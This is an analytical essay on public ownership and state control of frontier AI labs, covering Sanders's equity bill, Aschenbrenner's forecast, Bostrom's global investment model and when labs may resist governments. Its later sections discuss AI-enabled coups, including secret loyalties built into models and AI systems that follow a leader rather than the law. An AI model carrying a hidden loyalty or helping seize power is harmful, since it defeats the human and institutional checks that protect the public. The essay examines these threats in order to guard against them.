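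In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, built by the Emirati company G42. OpenAI presents such projects as a way to spread AI on democratic terms, with the American government's cooperation, rather than leave the market to China. The main limits on this partnership come from the American government, which licenses exports of the chips. American law also gives labs a reason to avoid giving foreign investors board seats or confidential technical information, since either can trigger a national security review.

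### The case for public ownership

Supporters of public ownership think the public has a right to money from AI companies and should have a say in what those companies build. The first claim is easier to accept, but the government doesn't need voting shares to satisfy it.

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth should benefit humanity. His bill compares AI to the natural resources that finance funds in places such as Alaska. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who replies that the governments in those places already owned or controlled the resources. Sanders's argument also supports a different set of beneficiaries than his bill does, since many of the writers and artists whose work trained the models are not American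 and would get nothing under it.

A better argument for sharing the money is that AI may reduce the demand for labour, so people who live on wages will need income from elsewhere. Roll Call reports that Amodei accepts this could happen but suggests taxes on the companies or on capital gains, which would not give the government any shareholder votes.

The payments in Sanders's plan would also be hard to finance. He estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. (This amount is annual, not monthly as stated in the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).) Sanders says the money would come from dividends, not from selling shares, and admits that many AI companies are not profitable. To pay out 5% of its value at the offer price, Anthropic would have to pay all its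 shareholders a total of about $55 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

Of the arguments for government shareholding, only the one about power requires voting shares. Sanders told the Associated Press, in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), that the public needs "a significant seat at the table". Nobody outside Anthropic elected its founders or trustees, and the directors of OpenAI's Foundation choose their own successors. A public commission would at least answer to elected officials.

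His commission has some good safeguards. Members would serve for five years, could not own shares in AI companies and would have to publish their votes. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court has recently limited Congress's power to protect officials in this way. No more than four could belong to the same party. But the president would choose them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so a party that held all three offices could pick every member.

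Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his bill partly undermines that goal. It bars the commission from using its votes in a way that coordinates the conduct of competing companies. The commission could oppose a risky release at one lab, but making every lab wait together might break this rule. Competition made Anthropic weaken its pledge to pause, and it would also make pausing difficult for a commission that had to treat each lab separately.

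### Owner and regulator at once

DeHaven's main objection is that the federal government cannot be neutral towards a company it partly owns. It also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. Suppose the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic when it ordered Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The order would have helped OpenAI, in which the government would have had a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Even if officials had acted only for security reasons, Anthropic would have had good reason to be suspicious.

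Owning the same percentage of every lab would mostly remove the government's reason to favour one over another. The government would still benefit from the whole industry's growth, much as the OpenAI Foundation benefits when OpenAI's share price rises. If households came to rely on the payments, a regulator who delayed a profitable model would also reduce voters' income. Sanders would forbid the fund from bailing out failing AI companies, but a later Congress could repeal the ban if the fund were losing value.

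The government arguably has this conflict of interest already, because it depends on AI for its military and wants American companies to beat Chinese ones. Openly held shares, with published votes, might even be easier to supervise than private phone calls between executives and officials. This is a fair argument for a fund with strict rules, but a much weaker one for a stake like the one Trump has discussed, which so far has no rules that anyone can examine.

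Other objections concern what ownership would do to the companies:

- The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks foreign customers would stop trusting American labs, as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei, Buntz reports.
- David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation "will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward", according to Lichtenberg.
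- Reason objects that commissioners who vote against a company's financial interests would reduce the value of the fund that is supposed to pay the public.

Sacks's warning applies more to Sanders's bill than to a 5% gift of non-voting shares, and foreign customers would probably care about the difference too. Reason identifies a real trade-off, but Sanders accepts it, since he wants the commission to stop harmful decisions even when they are profitable.

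Sanders's bill would also make it much harder for labs to raise money. To keep the government's share at half, a lab would have to give the Treasury a new share for every share it sold to investors or issued to staff, so investors would get about half as much of the company for their money. A lab that needed hundreds of billions of dollars for computing would have a strong reason to borrow instead, perhaps from its chip suppliers. It would then depend more on the companies whose power Sanders wants to reduce.

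## Proposals for a state-run AGI project, and whether labs should resist governments

A government that owns shares in a lab still leaves the lab's managers to run it. Some writers expect or want a state to go further and direct AGI development. Their proposals differ on who would own the computers, who would employ the researchers and who could stop the work, and a lab's chances of refusing a government depend on all three.

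### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of a state project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration first, perhaps an AI that could hack critical systems or help amateurs make bioweapons. The leading labs would then "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies would join. Countries outside the alliance could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

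Aschenbrenner expects a government AGI project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with labs, cloud providers and the government forming a joint venture through defence contracts. He does not think the military has to employ the researchers.

He argues that private labs should not do this work alone because they can't protect their models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. Competition would also push them to hurry through the most dangerous period, whereas a single project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems. He thinks it would be reckless to leave the most powerful weapon in the world to a chief executive or a nonprofit board. He argues that democratic institutions have restrained armies for centuries, while the labs' special governance "collapsed the first time" anyone tested it. That fairly describes OpenAI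 in November 2023, but Anthropic has since kept its two limits on military use under much heavier pressure.

He calls his main claim a prediction, not a recommendation, but it is hard to test because he allows for so many forms of government involvement. The prediction has nearly come true if ordinary defence contracts count. If it requires merged labs and trillions of dollars from Congress, neither had happened by November 2026, though his deadline had not yet passed.

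*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet governments mostly buy them from private companies. Nationalising an industry is expensive, and a state can usually keep its technological lead without doing so. The examples are good, but none of those technologies seemed likely to give one country a decisive military advantage within months. If officials come to believe that AGI would give such an advantage, they may well accept the expense.

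*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) agrees with Aschenbrenner that states will not let a company govern a technology with military uses on its own terms. But it expects governments to control labs through competition between them, because a government with only one capable supplier has no leverage. The Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 fits this prediction better than it fits a merger. After discovering how much it relied on Anthropic, the Pentagon signed up seven other companies.

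### Control without buying the companies

A president might be able to create a state project without nationalising anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how this could work under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. The government could claim most of the advanced computing power for its own project. Other labs would keep their staff, shares and charters but would lack the computing power to train frontier models.

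This method exploits the labs' greatest weakness, their dependence on a few suppliers of computing power. Trusts and founder shares would not protect against it. But its legal basis is untested, and seizing computers doesn't give a government the people who know how to use them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question which incentives might persuade companies to join a national project.

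Other proposals would keep the labs private and add a public competitor. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, recommends publicly owned cloud infrastructure, data and model development, as well as utility-style regulation, according to notes published under the same title. Sam Altman has also suggested that governments build and own AI infrastructure and keep the profits, as The Standard reported in *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. He wrote this a day after OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of government loan guarantees for AI infrastructure. Public data centres could also help OpenAI if it were allowed to rent them.

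Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two labs if investors lose faith in them. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator who proposed the 50% share tax.) They say both companies began as safer alternatives to big tech and then gave in to the same market incentives. But investors have not lost faith in Anthropic, whose shares rose on the first day of trading, and OpenAI has yet to list.

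The main objection to public ownership is that politics would replace competition. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns that officials would decide which firms deserve support and which uses of AI are acceptable. The Fable 5 order suggests that officials can do some of this without public ownership. The warning applies less to a public lab that competes with private ones, because customers who dislike its decisions can switch to a private lab.

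### An international laboratory

However well it is run, a national project answers to only one country. Some proposals would therefore have several governments build AGI together, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Countries held shares in Intelsat and had votes roughly in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it, although one of its two governing bodies gave every country a single vote.

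*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States. The partnership would do all frontier training at one computing cluster, and several parties would share the decisions. The paper compares this with leaving the work to big tech companies or national governments. It finds companies less secure than states and worse at preventing misuse, and expects shared decisions to make misuse less likely. An inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty, both modelled on those for nuclear weapons, would deal with countries outside the partnership.

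An international laboratory would give more people a say than an American one, but it would be slow to set up, and an employee from any member country could steal its secrets. It also would not stop others from competing, just as Intelsat, the international satellite organization, did not stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building their own network. To have the only AGI project, the members would need a separate agreement to shut down all the others. If the United States and China were willing to sign that, many of the other problems would already be much easier to solve.

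### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI in private companies but letting people all over the world buy shares in them. He thinks this does better than the state models on inclusiveness (how many people share in the profits and control), incentive compatibility (whether powerful people would support the arrangement), and practicality (whether anyone could set it up before AGI arrives). He also wants an arrangement that could survive the strain of the period when AI's abilities grow fastest.

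In its full form, the model would work like this:

- Investors everywhere, including the governments of rival countries, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country.
- Shares could carry different numbers of votes, and only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI might be able to buy those with the most.
- The host government would regulate the companies and could block a product or halt development until they met its safety standards.
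- The same government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them.
- The companies would spread data centres across several countries to make them harder to seize.

Bostrom suggests giving foreign countries cryptographic keys. The data centres would run only while enough of these countries kept sending approval, so a group of them could shut the machines down if the host government seized the company.

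Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the labs because rich and powerful people would lose money in a government takeover. Rival states would also have a peaceful way to profit from AGI, which might make them slightly less desperate to build it first. The company and its host government could each block what the other wanted, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better. A single company could pause more easily, while several would be closer to the present situation.

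In his comparison with nationalisation, Bostrom notes that the United States has only 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. He expresses the difference as a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project in which every citizen had an equal stake would score 0.96.

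That difference is small, and another measure reverses it. In the American project, half of the stake would belong to half of all Americans, or 2.1% of the world's population. Bostrom reports that the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and he thinks shares are more concentrated than wealth overall. Under his model, about 1% of humanity would therefore hold half of the stake. He anticipates this objection and responds that taxes, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds would spread the benefits more widely, and that an American project might not stay under democratic control.

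When Bostrom posted the paper online, some readers objected that his proposal would reward the founders and early investors of AGI companies, who they believed had made a catastrophe more likely. He answered that people invested under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards, and that governments could still tax very large fortunes more heavily. Another reader pointed out that Bostrom presents his model as cheap for governments and agreeable to the industry, but that it loses these advantages the more it relies on regulation and public spending to protect everyone else. Some rejected any plan for building AGI because they expect AGI to kill everyone.

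Anthropic, now listed and partly owned by Gulf state funds, looks much like Bostrom's model. But its founders control most general votes, so a foreign buyer gets a share of the profits and very little influence. Bostrom's example also includes founder shares with 1,000 votes each, although he says votes should ideally be spread widely. Unless they are, outsiders could invest in his companies but would have little say in how they are run.

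His promise against nationalisation, meant to reassure investors, also conflicts with democratic control because it would restrict what future voters could do if they changed their minds. An American government is also unlikely to let foreign countries switch off data centres it considers vital to its defence.

Bostrom concedes that ordinary regulation may be too slow for fast-moving AI. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company, and in extreme cases a public-private partnership. Such a partnership would differ from Aschenbrenner's proposal mainly in who profits and whether the company can still refuse.

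### What company leaders have said

Just after the Pentagon cut off Anthropic and made a deal with OpenAI, Altman wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Futurism. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. By April he was arguing against nationalisation and for partnerships between companies and the government.

In the same round of questions on X, Altman said he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government. But according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he also promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. He was renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon at the time, which gave him a reason to sound cooperative, yet he still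 ruled out one of the two things Anthropic had refused.

Alex Karp runs Palantir, a software company that sells heavily to the military. He warned that the government would nationalise AI if companies took away white-collar jobs while refusing to serve the military (Gioino, 2026, *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*). He feared a "horseshoe effect", in which left and right would agree on little except taking over the industry. Elon Musk replied that this was a "good point".

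Palantir used Claude in its defence products, so Karp stood to lose from Anthropic's dispute with the government. He argues that companies should cooperate if they want to stay private, but that doesn't settle whether cooperating is right. So far the evidence supports only the part of his warning about economic resentment. The government punished Anthropic for its refusal but did not try to nationalise it, and the most serious bill for public ownership came from a senator worried about who would get AI's wealth and power.

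### Why elected governments have the better claim

Under several theories of legitimate authority, it matters a great deal that nobody elected the people who run the labs. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reviews these theories to ask whether a superintelligence could ever govern, but they apply to people too. John Rawls held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can recognise. Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse group deliberating together makes better decisions than individual experts, however capable. If she is right, even the most knowledgeable founders should not decide alone.

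In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) applies a similar argument to Anthropic, which publishes a "constitution" of principles for Claude. He accepts that the company takes the task seriously and that its researchers have shown the public can help write such principles. But he argues that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy", and that transparency isn't one either. He wants public institutions to hold authority over AI, for example by having citizens draft the documents that govern a model's training.

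*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that AI companies exercise what amounts to public authority without public authorisation. It proposes that governments and companies regulate together, with binding legal limits and ways for affected people to contest the rules. The lack of authorisation is a strong argument for laws that bind labs, but a much weaker one for a state-run lab, because a secret state project could give the public less say than a well-regulated company would.

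The argument is also a limited reason to obey. Officials get their authority from the law as well as from elections, so an order without a legal basis does not have the voters' authority just because a president issued it. The government conceded that Hegseth's boycott had no basis in statute. AGI would also affect billions of people who cannot vote in American elections. That weakens the government's claim to decide for everyone, but it does not strengthen the founders' claim, because those people did not choose the founders either.

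### AI-enabled seizures of power

Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the ministries, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this safeguard by doing those people's work. It describes three dangers. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later trust with weapons or government. A small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

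The danger comes from people who run AI labs as well as from heads of state and military officers. A lab's chief executive may be in the best position to hide a loyalty in a model, because he can influence how the company trains it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns of power grabs by politicians in office and by people at companies that build military systems.

These scenarios are speculative, but governments have already used simpler AI against their own people. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) studied six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found that officials had repurposed administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and that some users ignored the human checks meant to prevent abuse. Systems under executive control, especially in military and security agencies, often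 operated outside formal oversight.

This undermines Aschenbrenner's best argument for a state chain of command. He trusts American institutions partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, but an AI that replaces them may not refuse. He makes a similar point against private labs. Once AI has automated most of the jobs at a lab, he thinks its chief executive could attempt a coup without employees' help. If so, moving the project into government would change who could attempt a coup without making one much harder.

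It would be safer if several independent bodies held advanced AI and could check each other. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies the separation of powers to states, companies, the public and AI systems. Its suggestions include competing public, private and open-source models, and an independent oversight body that can compel evidence. Davidson and his co-authors also want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and they want several parties to have access to the most capable models.

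But adding more parties does not necessarily make abuse less likely. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems could also help authoritarians, because responsibility was divided among so many parties that none was accountable for the result. Competing labs may also rush, as Anthropic did when it weakened its pledge to pause. Each party therefore needs specific duties and someone able to enforce them. For labs, the enforcer would usually be a government, so the fear of coups does not justify freeing labs from government oversight.

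### Declining a sale, fighting an order and disobeying one

A lab can resist the government by declining to sell it something, challenging an order in court, or disobeying a lawful order. These acts need very different justifications, but people who ask whether labs should "resist" often don't distinguish between them.

| What the lab does | If elected governments have the better claim | If the main danger is a seizure of power |
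|---|---|---|
| Declines to sell | Acceptable, unless a valid law requires the sale | A useful check, though another lab may sell instead |
| Challenges an order in court | Acceptable, because a public court decides | Useful while the courts are independent |
| Disobeys a lawful order | Wrong in a working democracy | Justified only if courts and elections no longer restrain the government |

By refusing to drop its two limits, Anthropic declined to sell on the Pentagon's terms. Such a refusal leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or ask Congress for a new law. The objection to such refusals is stronger if the lab is the only capable supplier, because its terms then come close to setting military policy. That is a good reason for governments to keep several suppliers, but a weak one for forcing a particular lab to sell.

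Suing is the easiest form of resistance to defend, because the lab asks a public institution to decide whether officials have exceeded their authority and accepts that it may lose. The main problem is that judges can be slow or very deferential in wartime. Anthropic chose to settle the Fable dispute instead of waiting for a ruling.

No frontier lab is known to have openly disobeyed a lawful order from the US government. Suppose Congress legalised mass surveillance, the courts upheld the law, and the president validly ordered OpenAI to help. Altman's promise would then require him to put his own reading of the Constitution above the Supreme Court's. Someone who thinks the surveillance is deeply wrong may still admire that, but it would be civil disobedience by a very powerful company. A chief executive planning to seize power himself would also claim to be defending the Constitution.

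The case for disobedience is much stronger if a government has cancelled elections or ignores its own courts, because a "lawful" order is then weak evidence of what the public has agreed to. Even so, the lab should refuse openly. If it secretly trained its models to disobey officials, it would be building the kind of hidden loyalty that Davidson and his co-authors fear, and the public would have to trust its motives. Directors and researchers who can't accept an order can also resign, which withholds their help without putting the company above the law.

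A state-run project would remove many of these options. There might be no separate company that could refuse a sale or sue, and Aschenbrenner expects researchers to have "reduced freedom to leave" for security reasons. Congress would have to provide other checks, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died.
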